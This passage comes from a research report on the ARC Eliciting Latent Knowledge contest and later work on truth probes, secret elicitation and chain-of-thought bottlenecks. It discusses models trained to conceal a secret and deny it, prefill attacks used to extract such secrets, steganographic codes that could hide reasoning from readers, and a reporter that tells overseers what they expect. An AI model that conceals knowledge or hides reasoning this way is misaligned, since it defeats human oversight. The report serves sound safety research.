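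In an invented two-dimensional example, truth moves an activation by $\pm(1, 0)$, and an unrelated feature adds $(1, 1)$ times a number between −1 and 1. The unrelated feature averages out, so the difference in means points along $(1, 0)$, the truth direction. The true and false points form two parallel slanted line segments, and the line that separates them with the widest margin runs parallel to both. Logistic regression converges on that line, so its probe direction is perpendicular to it, along $(1, -1)$, which is 45 degrees from the truth direction.

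Both kinds of probe, and a third method that needs no truth labels (contrast-consistent search), transferred well in the 13B and 70B models. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers labeled over 95% of the Spanish translation statements correctly. Prompting the model with a few worked examples was a surprisingly weak baseline. Probes trained on the plausibility set did well where truth and probability are correlated, but worse than chance on some datasets where they diverge. These results are good evidence that the larger models represent something relevant to truth beyond how likely a text is.

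Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the model uses the direction that a probe finds. They scaled $\theta$ so that adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one in the eyes of the probe. They added it to the activations of false translation statements, subtracted it for true ones, and watched the model's answers. Let $d^+$ and $d^-$ be the average of $P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$ over true and false statements, and $d^-_*$ the average over false statements after the change. The effect is

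$$\frac{d^-_* - d^-}{d^+ - d^-},$$

which is 0 if nothing happens and 1 if the model now calls false statements true as confidently as it does real truths. With invented values of $d^+ = 0.8$, $d^- = -0.8$ and $d^-_* = 0.56$, the effect is $1.36 / 1.6 = 0.85$. The measured values include these:

| Model | Training statements | Probe | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | Cities and negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 |
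| 13B | Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| 13B | Cities and negations | Contrast-consistent search | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| 13B | Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 70B | Cities and negations | Mass-mean | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 70B | Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 70B | Cities and negations | Contrast-consistent search | 0.55 | 0.96 |
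| 70B | Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13B model, the mass-mean direction has far more influence than the others, although all the probes classify the translation statements about equally well. So a probe can be accurate without finding what the model relies on. However, a direction derived from likely and unlikely text, without truth labels, still moved false statements most of the way to "true". Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain this, but suggested that the reason may be the test statements, for which truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95. The interventions are therefore weaker evidence than the transfer to negated statements that the model represents truth in particular.

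Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, so they could not separate "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". They acknowledged this limitation, which is the most important one for ELK. In the vault notation, $T = H$ on all their data, so a probe for what people believe would have scored just as well.

Nor does continuity help here. Any probe of this form satisfies

$$|p(x) - p(x')| \le \tfrac{1}{4}\,\lVert\theta\rVert\,\lVert x - x'\rVert,$$

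so its answers can't jump between nearby activations. But the bound holds whether $\theta$ tracks truth or popular belief, and gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Marks and Tegmark do not invoke continuity. One could call a linear probe a smooth reporter and trace it back to the contest entry, but that link would be the reader's own.

### Two classifiers with the same answers

Marks addressed this ambiguity directly in the following spring. Marks (2024), in *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers*, starts from a deliberately pessimistic assumption, that people cannot tell a good model from a bad one by anything the models output. Whatever evidence remains has to come from how the models arrive at their outputs. To make this precise he used classifiers, models that only sort inputs into categories. Two classifiers $C_1$ and $C_2$ agree on an ambiguous set of inputs $D_a$:

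$$C_1(x) = C_2(x) \quad \text{for all } x \sim D_a.$$

One classifier reaches its answers in the intended way and the other does not, so their answers differ on some inputs from the full task $D$. The tester can inspect their internal activations on inputs from $D_a$ and must predict which will be more accurate on $D$. In the hard version, the tester sees no other inputs from the task. In the relaxed version, the tester may also see inputs on which the classifiers disagree, but isn't told which classifier is right.

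ELK is one of his two main examples. In it, one classifier sorts statements by whether they are true, according to the best guess of a model that knows more than any human, and the other sorts them by whether smart humans think they are true. These correspond to the direct translator and the human simulator in the vault example.

The post accompanied a preprint, *Sparse Feature Circuits*, in which Marks and his coauthors had solved a simple case of the hard version. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to recognize professions. In the training data, profession and gender always went together (all the nurses were women, for instance), so a classifier for gender would have fit just as well. The classifier mostly learned gender. On balanced data, where the two vary separately, it was 87% accurate for gender and only 62% for profession.

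They then looked for the fault without using the balanced data. They broke the model's activations into features with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few parts that people can often interpret. (Hoagy Cunningham, who had extended his own contest entry in public, was the first author of a 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders.) They kept the 67 features that contributed most to the classifier's answers on the ambiguous data, and read the texts that most strongly activated each one. Of these features, 55 seemed to be about gender, which was enough to show that the classifier would generalize badly.

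Switching off the 55 features raised the classifier's accuracy at predicting profession to 89%. Retraining the last step on the same ambiguous data then raised it to 93%, as good as a classifier trained on balanced data from the start. Marks thought this was the strongest demonstration so far that interpretability research could reduce existential risk from AI.

One reader doubted that the experiment counted as the hard version. The sparse autoencoders had learned from a large body of general text, which surely contains female professors and male nurses, and this text may have supplied information that the rules exclude. Marks replied that the ambiguous biographies alone would have allowed much the same interpretation, since some features respond only to female pronouns and anyone would notice this. He granted that the tester could not then strictly rule out a feature for "female pronouns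 that refer to a nurse", but he thought this hypothesis slightly crazy. He thought such hypotheses might be harder to dismiss with larger models and subtler behavior.

He was much less hopeful about ELK itself. He expected the first two steps, finding the features and ranking them, to go mostly fine and the third to fail completely. If the bad classifier contains a feature for "true according to smart humans", a person who reads its top examples will see a list of true statements, just as they would for a feature for "true". The method would then have replaced a hard question about a model with an equally hard question about a feature. He thought this problem arose because researchers interpret features by what activates them and what they promote, which again means relying on inputs and outputs.

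Marks saw two ways forward. Researchers could learn to understand a feature by its role among other features instead of by its examples, or they could look for special cases in which the bad model has to represent something easy to detect. His best candidate was measurement tampering. A classifier that relies on what the vault's cameras show must always use a representation of the cameras, while one that tracks the diamond need not. Interpretability tools should be able to detect whether an answer depended on that representation. He thought solving this case would be almost as useful as solving ELK in general.

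### A secret planted in a model

By 2025 Marks was also working on models that their developers had trained to conceal something. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) set up three tests with such models in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. Marks is the last of the paper's seven authors.

In one test, the secret is the user's gender. The experimenters fine-tune a model (train an existing model further on chosen examples) until its replies fit the fact that the user is a woman, but it denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly. ARC's usual evidence that a predictor knew something had the same form.

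A second language model then acts as the auditor and tries to guess the secret, using the information that the elicitation technique under test provides. Black-box techniques use only what the first model writes in response to chosen inputs, while white-box techniques also use its internals. The experimenters planted the secret, so they can check the guess, and they judge each technique by whether it helps the auditor guess correctly. If a secret has two possible values, the auditor has to be right clearly more than half the time to show that a technique works.

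The most effective techniques in all three settings were black-box prefill attacks, in which the tester writes the beginning of the model's reply and the model continues from there. A tester could, for example, start a sentence that stops just before stating the user's gender. The training to deny knowledge shaped how the model responds to questions, and it may have much less effect when the model is completing a half-finished sentence.

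Despite ARC's interest in a model's internal structure, the methods that worked best in these tests did not look inside the model. But the tests are easier than ELK in ways that favor such methods.

### Why planted knowledge is the easier case

The experimenters chose the secrets, so they could tell when a guess was wrong. ELK concerns knowledge that no human can check, so in its vault example, a technique that returned only what a human would believe would look like a success.

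Planted secrets are also facts that people already have words for, such as the user's gender. Researchers don't have to work out how the model's concept of gender corresponds to the human one, so ontology mismatch, the problem that caused so many contest entries to fail, hardly arises. A technique that extracts these secrets very well could still be useless for facts that the model represents in its own terms.

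The fine-tuned model is also silent for a different reason, because it has learned to withhold an answer that it would otherwise give. A human simulator isn't withholding anything, so if a tester opens its reply with "In fact, the diamond is", it would naturally still continue with whatever a person who had watched the video would write. The success of prefill attacks on planted secrets is therefore weak evidence that they would work on a human simulator, and Cywiński and colleagues did not test one.

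Such tests make it possible to compare techniques because the answer is known. Cywiński and colleagues call their models a testbed and released them with the code as a public benchmark. A technique that can't recover a deliberately planted secret is a poor candidate for anything harder, so the tests can at least eliminate some techniques. Marks had made a broader argument in 2024, when he proposed looking for special cases of ELK in which current tools have a good chance, instead of waiting for a method that covers every case. This will not satisfy someone who accepts ARC's worst-case standard, because it puts off the cases that matter most to ARC.

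Marks and his coauthors have since moved toward studying secrets that they did not train into the models themselves. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, listed in the bibliography *Samuel Marks* with a date of March 2026, appears from its title to use models that already withhold information because their developers censored them. This would answer the complaint that fine-tuning by the experimenters produces artificially shallow secrets, but not the complaint about checking, since a tester who scores such a model still has to know what the developers censored.

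The same bibliography has three more titles close to the question. *AuditBench*, from February 2026, evaluates auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviors, so the target is a behavior rather than knowledge. *Introspection Adapters*, from April 2026, is about training models to report behaviors they have learned. *Activation Oracles*, from 2025, is about training language models to explain activations in general, which is close to the job ARC gave the reporter. If people supply the training answers, it is an open question how such a model will answer where there are no labels, as it is for any reporter that learns from human labels.

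Marks also wrote about honesty in shorter pieces. His forum profile, *Sam Marks*, lists a post of 25 November 2025 on evaluating honesty and lie-detection techniques with a varied set of dishonest models. Other posts from that autumn cover different subjects, including a tool for auditing models and a way of training them that limits bad behavior. The series on what models know is part of a wider body of work on AI safety, and the bibliography lists at least 31 papers from 2023 to 2026.

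### What Marks says about ELK

In the comments on his 2024 post, Marks complained that people sort alignment research into two camps and put interpretability in the wrong one for his purposes. He wrote that he thought of his agenda "as attempting to make progress on ELK (or on special cases thereof)". Together with the citation in his paper with Tegmark, this statement is fairly direct evidence that the later experiments continue work on the problem ARC posed.

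He seems to have said much less about the contest. No public statement turned up in which he credits the prize, or the work on his entry, with his choice of career. The dates are consistent with such an influence. His Harvard home page, *Samuel Marks*, gives May 2023 as the date of his doctorate. He had studied p-adic Hodge theory and prismatic cohomology, in pure mathematics, and then became a postdoctoral researcher in interpretability under David Bau at Northeastern University. He entered the contest as a doctoral student in a field remote from machine learning, and a little under two years later he had a paper on truth in language models.

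In between, Marks took part in MATS, a program that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. According to its profile *Sam Marks*, he was in the summer 2022 cohort, which had 31 fellows and seven mentors. ARC was among the mentors' organizations. The cohort spent five weeks online and then eight in Berkeley. The prize may have led him to the program, or he may already have been leaving mathematics when he entered the contest. His entry won the largest award of the first round, which suggests that he had thought hard about alignment before he received any prize money.

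He now leads a team at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. According to a second profile, *Samuel Marks* by MATS, the team aims to oversee AI systems by checking for anything suspicious in the cognitive processes behind their behavior, for example by detecting lies that their outputs do not reveal. His papers on the question run from October 2023 to at least the spring of 2026, which would count as sustained work if he had submitted probes or audits to ARC. He had instead submitted a proposal based on continuity, and no later work on it turned up, so by this report's criteria he pursued the same question by another method.

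## Later work by the other winners and entrants

Scott Viteri, who won $10,000 in the first round, published a paper on the written reasoning of language models in April 2024 and was still revising it in 2026. In an appendix, he and his coauthors apply their training method to the contest's example of the diamond in the vault.

The content of Viteri's winning entry is unknown, because ARC didn't describe it or include him in its list of people by strategy. The nearest thing to it is his February 2022 forum post, *REPL’s and ELK*. That post continues an earlier one of his, which the LessWrong index dates to 15 February, the day the contest closed. ARC had received his winning entry before 14 January, so *REPL’s and ELK* came at least a month later and may contain a different idea.

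In the post, a human and a strong AI act on the same environment in step with each other. The human has a utility function $U_H$, defined on states of the human's own model of the world. The AI reasons in another model and can't apply $U_H$ directly, so Viteri proposed learning a map $F$ between the two. If $F$ takes each state $s$ of the machine's model to the matching state of the human's, the AI can use

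$$U_M(s) = U_H(F(s)).$$

This $F$ is a direct translator for whole states instead of single questions. As in ARC's original problem, the difficulty is finding a property that distinguishes the right map from all the others that fit the training data.

### Reasoning through a bottleneck

Viteri's later research started somewhere else. Language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Earlier experiments had found that changing these steps may leave the answer as it was, so the answer need not depend on them. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, made it depend on them. The model reads a question and writes a limited amount of reasoning. The experimenters then take the question away, and the model has to predict the answer from the reasoning alone. ("Markovian" describes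 a process whose next step depends only on its present state, which here is the written reasoning.)

Let $q$ be the question, $a$ the correct answer and $c$ the reasoning that the model in training writes. A frozen copy of the original model writes its own reasoning $c'$ for comparison. The reward is

$$R_\theta = \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid c) - \ln \pi'(a \mid c'),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi'$ are the probabilities that the trained and frozen models give to the answer. If the trained model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and the frozen one gives it 0.15, the reward is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. If training has changed nothing, the reward is about zero.

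For each question the model writes a batch of different attempts, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. The same network also has to read the reasoning, so the gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R_\theta] = \mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta\, \nabla_\theta \ln u_\theta(c \mid q) + \nabla_\theta R_\theta\big],$$

where $u_\theta(c \mid q)$ is the probability of writing $c$ after reading $q$. The first term improves the network as a writer and the second improves it as a reader. There is also a penalty for departing from the kind of reasoning that the frozen model would write.

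A network that both writes and reads the text could invent a private code, the steganography that broke the simplest entries in ARC's largest family. It could work out the answer while reading the question and hide it in the text, or encode the question itself in odd phrasing and decode it later. Viteri and his coauthors rely on three things to prevent this. First, the penalty discourages strange text. Second, the length limit restricts how much the text can carry. In one task the model reads 200 tokens of a Wikipedia article, writes 50, and must then predict the next 100, so it can't simply write those 100 tokens down. Third, for questions with answers short enough to fit, their argument is about computation. A network does a fixed amount of work per token, so it can't finish a hard problem while reading and has to use the written tokens for the working. They accept that a code is still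 possible in principle.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, on five kinds of question. The last column below shows results for a model that had the same training but could still see the question when it answered. The figures come from the 2026 version.

| Task | Before training | Reasoning alone | Reasoning and question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
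| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| Math word problems (GSM8K) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| Simpler word problems (SVAMP) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |

(ARC-Challenge is another unrelated use of the letters ARC.) Hiding the question lowers the score by 3.6 points on average, but by 13.2 on the exam questions. The gains also vary by model. The same training raised Qwen3 4B from 13.0% to 71.6% on the word problems but left it at 0.5% on the sums.

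The trained model's reasoning is easy to follow, at least in the printed examples. Given fifteen numbers that add up to 761, the frozen model wrote general advice about adding numbers in groups. The trained model kept a running total (1 + 47 = 48, 48 + 35 = 83, and so on) and reached 761.

Viteri and colleagues tested how much the answers depend on the reasoning text by deleting tokens, replacing characters or digits, or cutting off one end, at five levels of severity. They then compared the two trained models. On the Wikipedia task, the model without access to the earlier text lost more log-probability than the one with access, by an average of 0.24 nats at the mildest level and 0.98 at the most severe. (An extra loss of 0.98 nats cuts a probability to a little over a third of its value.) Its accuracy fell by 25 percentage points more on the science questions, averaged over the kinds of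 damage, and by 11 more on the simpler word problems. On the sums, the damage affected it slightly less than the other model. Part of the gap follows from the setup, because the model with access to the earlier text still has the question when all the reasoning is gone. The test confirms that the answers depend on the text but gives little information about whether the text means what it appears to mean.

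A better check for private codes is to give the text to a different model. Hoagy Cunningham made a similar proposal in 2022, that one system should continue from another's notes. Viteri and colleagues gave Llama's reasoning on the word problems to Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2. As training made the reasoning more useful to Llama, it also became more useful to the other three. The researchers thought that GPT-2, which is much smaller, should be unable to decode sophisticated steganography.

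This is evidence against a code that carries all the useful information. It is weaker evidence against a code that adds to the plain meaning, since the outside readers could ignore the addition and still benefit. The word problems are also an easy case, because the reasoning may end by stating the answer. In one example, about the weights of two frogs, the last sentence gives the difference as 108 pounds, so a reader only has to copy it.

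### Useful to a person, or to another AI

The appendix on ELK uses ARC's vault problem, in which the AI might say what it thinks happened to the diamond or what the person who labeled the data would think. Viteri and colleagues propose using reinforcement learning to train the AI to write messages that let a person predict the next camera frames. Researchers can measure how informative a message is from inputs and outputs alone, whereas honesty depends on something inside the model. The training could also continue after the AI becomes better than any human at predicting the video, because the reward depends on how well the message helps the reader predict it.

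The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had considered this idea in 2022 and rejected it. At the end of its contest results, it described a strategy that rewards a reporter for answers that help a human predict future video. ARC objected that the human simulator is better at this than the direct translator. The human simulator has already predicted the video, and it answers as if the world worked the way the human expects, so a human who trusts its answers will predict well.

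To illustrate the objection with invented numbers, suppose that thieves have taken the diamond but the camera will keep showing it. A viewer who is told "the diamond is on the pedestal" gives the next frame a probability of 0.95. A viewer who is told "the diamond is gone", and doesn't know the camera can be fooled, gives it 0.10. The false message therefore scores $\ln 0.95 - \ln 0.10 \approx 2.25$ nats higher than the true one. A fuller true message, "the diamond is gone and someone is feeding the camera old footage", would raise the probability to about 0.95, but this would only tie with the false message. An honest message would score higher only if a later frame revealed the theft, and ARC's list of unfavorable conditions includes tampering that no further action can expose.

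The Alignment Research Center granted that a human simulator would need more computation if it had to fit the future video, and that this might favor honesty. But it answered that this leads back to an older counterexample, in which the predictor can predict that tampering will succeed before it has computed what really happened.

In the appendix, Viteri and colleagues write that their approach favors the second behavior in their list, saying what the labeler would think. That may be a slip, since their aim in the passage is to go beyond what human labelers can judge. Taken literally, though, the sentence agrees with ARC's objection.

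None of their experiments tests this, because the question tasks have known answers, no one tampers with anything, and the reader is always a language model. They leave studies with human readers to future work. In practice, the method is therefore closer to the contest's largest family of entries, which rewarded a reporter for being useful to another AI, than to the proposal in the appendix. Most of those entries had the second AI guess the predictor's activations, while Viteri's method has it predict an answer or the text that comes next. The closest published entry is by Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, whose predictor has to forecast the video through questions and answers in plain language. The length limit and the penalty in the 2024 training serve roughly the same purpose as the penalties they proposed.

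Viteri and his coauthors cite ARC's original report for the vault example but don't mention the contest or any entry, including Viteri's own. A reader could still take the Markovian paper as a first experiment on a contest idea.

By the earlier definition, Viteri worked on the same question again after the contest, in at least part of one paper. It is impossible to tell whether he used the same strategy without seeing his entry. Even if the entry had proposed exactly this bottleneck, successive versions of one paper would not count as a sustained research line, which requires two works at least a year apart. The 2022 post can't count as the second work because its idea is a map between two models of the world, while the paper's idea is a message that a reader can use to make predictions.

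### The people ARC named in March 2022

The final results named 32 people by strategy. One is Karnofsky, who could not be paid, and five had already won in the first round. That leaves 26 new names, who presumably won in the second round:

| Strategy | People named for the first time |
|---|---|
| Useful to another AI | Hoagy Cunningham, Gary Dunkerley, Gabor Fuisz, Curtis Huebner, Victoria Krakovna, Ramana Kumar, James Lucassen, John Maxwell, Edmund Mills, James Payor, Mary Phuong, Andreas Robinson, Stefan Schouten, Carl Shulman, Simon Skade, Vikrant Varma |
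| Fewer parts of the predictor | Bryan Chen, Kevin Wang, Thane Ruthenis |
| Sequence of reporters | Derek Shiller, Beth Barnes, Nate Thomas, Oam Patel |
| Compression | Adam Jermyn, Nicholas Schiefer |
| Causal interventions | Abram Demski |

This time, the Alignment Research Center did not say how much each winner received. Its list omits Viteri and Holly Mandel. Including them and the anonymous "P", the contest had 33 known prizewinners.

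Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, another $10,000 winner from the first round, is listed under the strategy of usefulness to another AI. More is known about his entry than about Viteri's, but that strategy covers ideas ranging from guessing activations to defending sensors. Deciding whether he continued with his idea would require comparing his later papers with the entry itself, so this report leaves him unclassified, along with most of the 26.

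Five of the 26 (Krakovna, Varma, Kumar, Cunningham and Demski) posted about ELK on the forum, all between 9 March and 30 April 2022, and only Cunningham clearly added to his own strategy. His 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders is general interpretability research and doesn't address how to get a model to report what humans can't check.

Rubi Hudson did further work on Demski's submitted strategy by explaining it to other readers in July 2022, four months after the results. Hudson is not among the people ARC listed, and may have won an honorable mention or may not have entered at all.

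Nicholas Schiefer, who entered a compression proposal with Adam Jermyn, shares his name with one of the 30 people credited on *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Viteri and colleagues cite that paper for the finding that altered reasoning may not affect the final answer, so the work of one probable winner helped to motivate another's. It would be a stretch to call this a continuation of the contest. The paper examines whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes, while the compression proposal was meant to limit the information available to the human simulator. One name among 30 also doesn't show who chose the subject.

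Jacob Hilton's later work is part of ARC's own research, but he was an established researcher before the contest began, so the prize is unlikely to explain why he was working on AI in 2024. He had co-written the 2021 paper that introduced GSM8K, the word problems on which Viteri later trained his models.

### The earlier proposals and Karnofsky's

The four people who received retroactive prizes had proposed their ideas before the contest opened. In a post, the Alignment Research Center restated proposals by Dalrymple, Kumar, Maxwell and another researcher, and gave one or two counterexamples to each. Most later entrants received no such public reply.

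Two of the four, Maxwell and Kumar, then entered the contest and appear in the March results. Maxwell, whose ELK post of 30 December 2021 is in the LessWrong index, is listed alone, and Kumar is listed with Krakovna and Varma. Both entries are in the category of usefulness to another AI. A published counterexample at least didn't deter them from entering, though the interval was only weeks. Dalrymple and Yonadav Shavit are not in the results. What the four did in later years is an open question.

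Unusually, Karnofsky wanted the contest to succeed for reasons unconnected with any entry. While it was running, he wrote an essay urging people to try it and explaining that it existed mostly to find people who ARC, then just Christiano and Mark Xu, might hire. He thought theoretical research of this kind was a bottleneck for reducing AI risk, because donors and advocates who wanted to help had too little idea of how hard the alignment problem was. He also thought that people who only fund or promote such research would judge it better if they had tried it themselves.

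On this account, the contest also succeeded with anyone who only became a better judge of alignment research. That was Karnofsky's aim for himself, and he was not excited by any of his own proposals as progress on alignment.

Another winner, who received $10,000 for an entry in the largest family, was also unsure whether their method was promising in practice. They posted the entry online after the results and argued that it survived ARC's steganography counterexamples. ARC paid for entries that its published counterexamples did not defeat, so someone could write a winning entry without expecting it to work on a real model. Two accounts can't establish that many winners felt this way, but if many did, they had little reason to spend the next two years on their ideas, whatever ARC went on to do.

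### Hours and feedback

Karnofsky said his first 10 to 15 hours of work included several hours of reading, several more of looking for counterexamples (partly on walks), and two or three of rereading passages to see whether an idea was viable. He spent another 10 to 15 hours on the proposals. A good part of the work felt like leisure to him.

Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the ELK report without working at ARC, had spent about 100 hours on the report itself. She guessed that with the finished report in hand she would have needed about 10 hours to understand it and have the seed of an idea, and 10 more to turn the seed into an algorithm with a counterexample. She put her chance of the $5,000 prize after that at about 50%. On those figures, a prize costs

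$$\frac{20\ \text{hours}}{0.5} = 40\ \text{hours},$$

or $125 an hour, and the chance of a larger prize makes the rate better than that.

In the same discussion, an ARC employee said that someone with a degree in mathematics or computer science and no background in alignment might be a good fit for alignment research if they could produce a decent proposal after about 30 hours, split evenly between reading, clearing up confusions and working on the proposal. People who had already thought a good deal about alignment should take two to eight hours, and many existing researchers less than one. The employee stressed that a person's ability could not be judged from failing this test. An experienced researcher who tried it reported spending about five hours with the report and one hour producing a proposal and the counterexample that broke it. Christiano then tidied up the proposal considerably.

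Entrants from outside the field were less sure of themselves. A machine-learning engineer with about seven years of experience came up with two strategies after two hours of reading, but they seemed so obvious that the engineer suspected a misunderstanding and did not want to waste ARC's time. An ARC employee replied that ARC would like to see them, and another commenter pointed out that anyone could email a few bullet points to check whether they were on the right track. A software engineer with 15 years of experience and almost no background in machine learning had spent about eight hours on the contest, expected to spend about 20 in total, and planned to take a day off work to continue. Both engineers wrote while the contest was still open, and neither reported back in that discussion.

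These volunteers were responding to an essay about the benefits of taking part, so they are probably keener than the average entrant. Even so, they reported spending only tens of hours. Someone who had spent a long weekend on an idea could leave it for another approach without giving up much.

ARC seems to have been fairly generous with feedback before the deadline. Karnofsky sent it a batch of rough ideas and got comments on them, though he was a board member and so not a typical correspondent. Several readers were impressed by how quickly ARC judged 197 proposals.

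After the results, getting a reply from ARC depended a good deal on luck. The entrant who proposed running the reporter's training in reverse had a long technical exchange with ARC, which ended with ARC promising to think about the proposal further. Another entrant's design built communication into the vault's AI. The predictor could instruct the part that acts on the world only through a randomized chain of reporters, each passing the message to the next in human terms. This was meant to make it harder for the reporters to settle on a hidden code. The entrant saw hardly any difference between this design and the family of proposals that had won prizes, and asked where it had gone wrong, but no reply appears in the thread.

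The Alignment Research Center apologized for any mistakes in its judgments and said it had no time to correct them. It did not publish the submissions, but encouraged people to post their own. It had also invited anyone with a promising idea after the deadline to email it, and said it might award a prize. Entrants who wanted to continue had no regular reviewer, however, and no further round to work toward.

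### Entries without an author

Of the 197 proposals, 141 won nothing and 24 received honorable mentions. ARC named no one for either group, so at least 165 proposals (84%) have no publicly known author, unless the entrants came forward themselves. Some of the unnamed entrants may have won prizes for other proposals.

In its results, the Alignment Research Center credited some families of approaches to named entrants and briefly described seven other approaches without crediting anyone. One of the seven was a reporter that is useful to a human.

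In one proposal, the designers collect judgments $H(1), \dots, H(N)$ from a series of overseers, each more careful than the last. They train the model on these judgments and hope that it extrapolates to the truth, which the series would eventually reach. ARC objects that the model may instead learn $H(M)$ for some $M$ a little larger than $N$, the judgment of an overseer who is better than any in the data but can still be fooled. The designers could label each judgment with its number $n$, so that a single $H(M)$ no longer fits all the data. But then the model may learn how the designers produce judgments for each $n$, and may behave badly when someone asks for an $H(n)$ that they could never have produced.

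Another approach is to train the reporter in simulated worlds, where the designers know the truth because they built the worlds. This would need a wide range of extremely realistic simulations, and a reporter that is honest in simulation may not stay honest outside it. If the designers use learned simulators to get the realism, they face the ELK problem again with the simulators.

A third proposal hides random parts of the input from the reporter. The human in the training data may have seen a clue in the hidden parts, so a reporter that imitates the human has to infer what the clue would have revealed. ARC's counterexample is a modified human simulator that gives its best answer under this uncertainty, assuming that the human was confident enough to answer.

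Some entrants wanted to train many reporters and keep those that agree with one another. This helps only if some of the reporters are honest, and if human simulators are easier to learn, agreement will favor the simulators. Others wanted to use AI assistants or debates to help people produce better labels. ARC replied that its human simulator already represents the limit of such a process, in which each AI helps humans train the next. It conceded that a simulator this strong might be too slow to be learned, or might answer every question correctly, but nobody had shown either. The remaining approach was to add sensors or make them harder to tamper with, but ARC was interested in the cases where tampering can't be prevented.

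Tracing these ideas through later research would not identify who submitted them. The ELK report already discussed AI assistance and debate, so a 2024 paper on debate could come from an unpaid entrant, from someone who read the report but never entered, or from someone who had heard of neither the report nor the contest. The strategies that are easiest to recognize in later research are therefore the worst evidence that the contest led to that research.

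### How many continued

The three-way comparison has been made for only three of the 33 known winners, Marks, Viteri and Cunningham, so there is no full count yet. Marks and Viteri both later worked on the same question, Marks by a different method and Viteri by one that may or may not have been in his entry. Cunningham developed his submitted strategy for 52 days and then published on another subject. None of the three did sustained research on the strategy he submitted, as far as his entry is known.

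The three are 9% of the 33, and they are not a representative sample. They attracted attention because they had published visible, relevant work under their own names, and a search that starts from published papers will find people who continued. The bias probably runs the other way for the strategies themselves, because an entrant who kept working on an idea privately, inside a company or in documents shared among friends, would look the same as one who gave it up.

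The same bias affects any comparison between winners and other entrants. Academics and forum writers leave dated papers and posts, while the software engineer who took a day off for the contest may publish nothing, even if they learned a lot from it. "P" asked not to be named, and looking for P's later papers would ignore that request. Winners were also more likely than other entrants to already have a career in the field, as Hilton did, so a high rate of later research among them would not show that the contest caused it. A fair test would compare winners with other entrants of similar background, but only ARC has the list of entrants.

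## Experiments on the same question by others

In December 2022, nine months after ARC announced the contest results, four researchers whom ARC had not listed as winners published a method that looks for what a language model knows without using human labels. Three more experimental papers followed within about a year. These papers are a natural place to look for ideas taken from the contest entries. All four cite ARC's 2021 report, but only one cites an individual entry, from which it takes a definition rather than a method.

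### A probe trained without labels

Nearly every strategy in the contest started from questions that humans had already answered, and the human simulator fits those answers perfectly. Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to avoid using such answers in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

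They take a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The model reads both versions, and they record its activations for each. The two sets of activations differ because the last word differs, and also because one version is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, they subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version. A linear probe then turns each activation into a probability of being true, $p_i^+$ for the "Yes" version of question $i$ and $p_i^-$ for the "No" version. Training minimizes

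$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p_i^+ - (1 - p_i^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p_i^+, p_i^-\}^2\Big).$$

The first term penalizes the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to one. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would avoid that penalty, so the second term adds a penalty when neither probability is near zero. If a probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, its loss is $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$. If it gives 0.5 and 0.5, its loss is 0.25, and if it gives 0 and 0, its loss is 1.

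The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", since swapping the two gives an equally consistent probe. Burns and colleagues scored each probe using whichever assignment was more accurate, and suggested that the logic of "and" could in principle identify the "true" end without labels.

They tested six models on ten sets of questions, but left one model out of the averages because it had already been trained on nine of the ten sets. For the other five, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, against 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias toward one answer. A probe trained with the correct labels reached 83.7%, so the new method closed about a quarter of the gap between the models' corrected answers and that probe. Results varied widely by model. Accuracy rose by 12.7 points for T5, which accounts for over 60% of the total gain, and fell by 2.2 points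 for RoBERTa.

In a test more relevant to ELK, the experimenters tried to mislead the model by putting a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, hoping that it would answer that one wrongly too. This lowered one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. But most of the models weren't misled, and a series of correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the strange prompt format may have caused the drop.

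Some contest entrants had also required consistent answers, as the Alignment Research Center (ARC) noted in its results, but only as a safeguard against steganography. In contrast-consistent search, consistency is the whole training objective. Burns and colleagues contrast ARC's worst-case theoretical problem with their own empirical one, which they thought researchers could make progress on with current models. They don't present their idea as a fix for anyone's entry.

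Consistency doesn't rule out the human simulator, though, because it is as consistent about negation as a direct translator. A person who would say that the diamond is in the vault would also deny that it is gone. Burns and colleagues were betting that few features in a real model would pass the consistency test, and that truth would be the easiest of them to find.

### What else the probe can find

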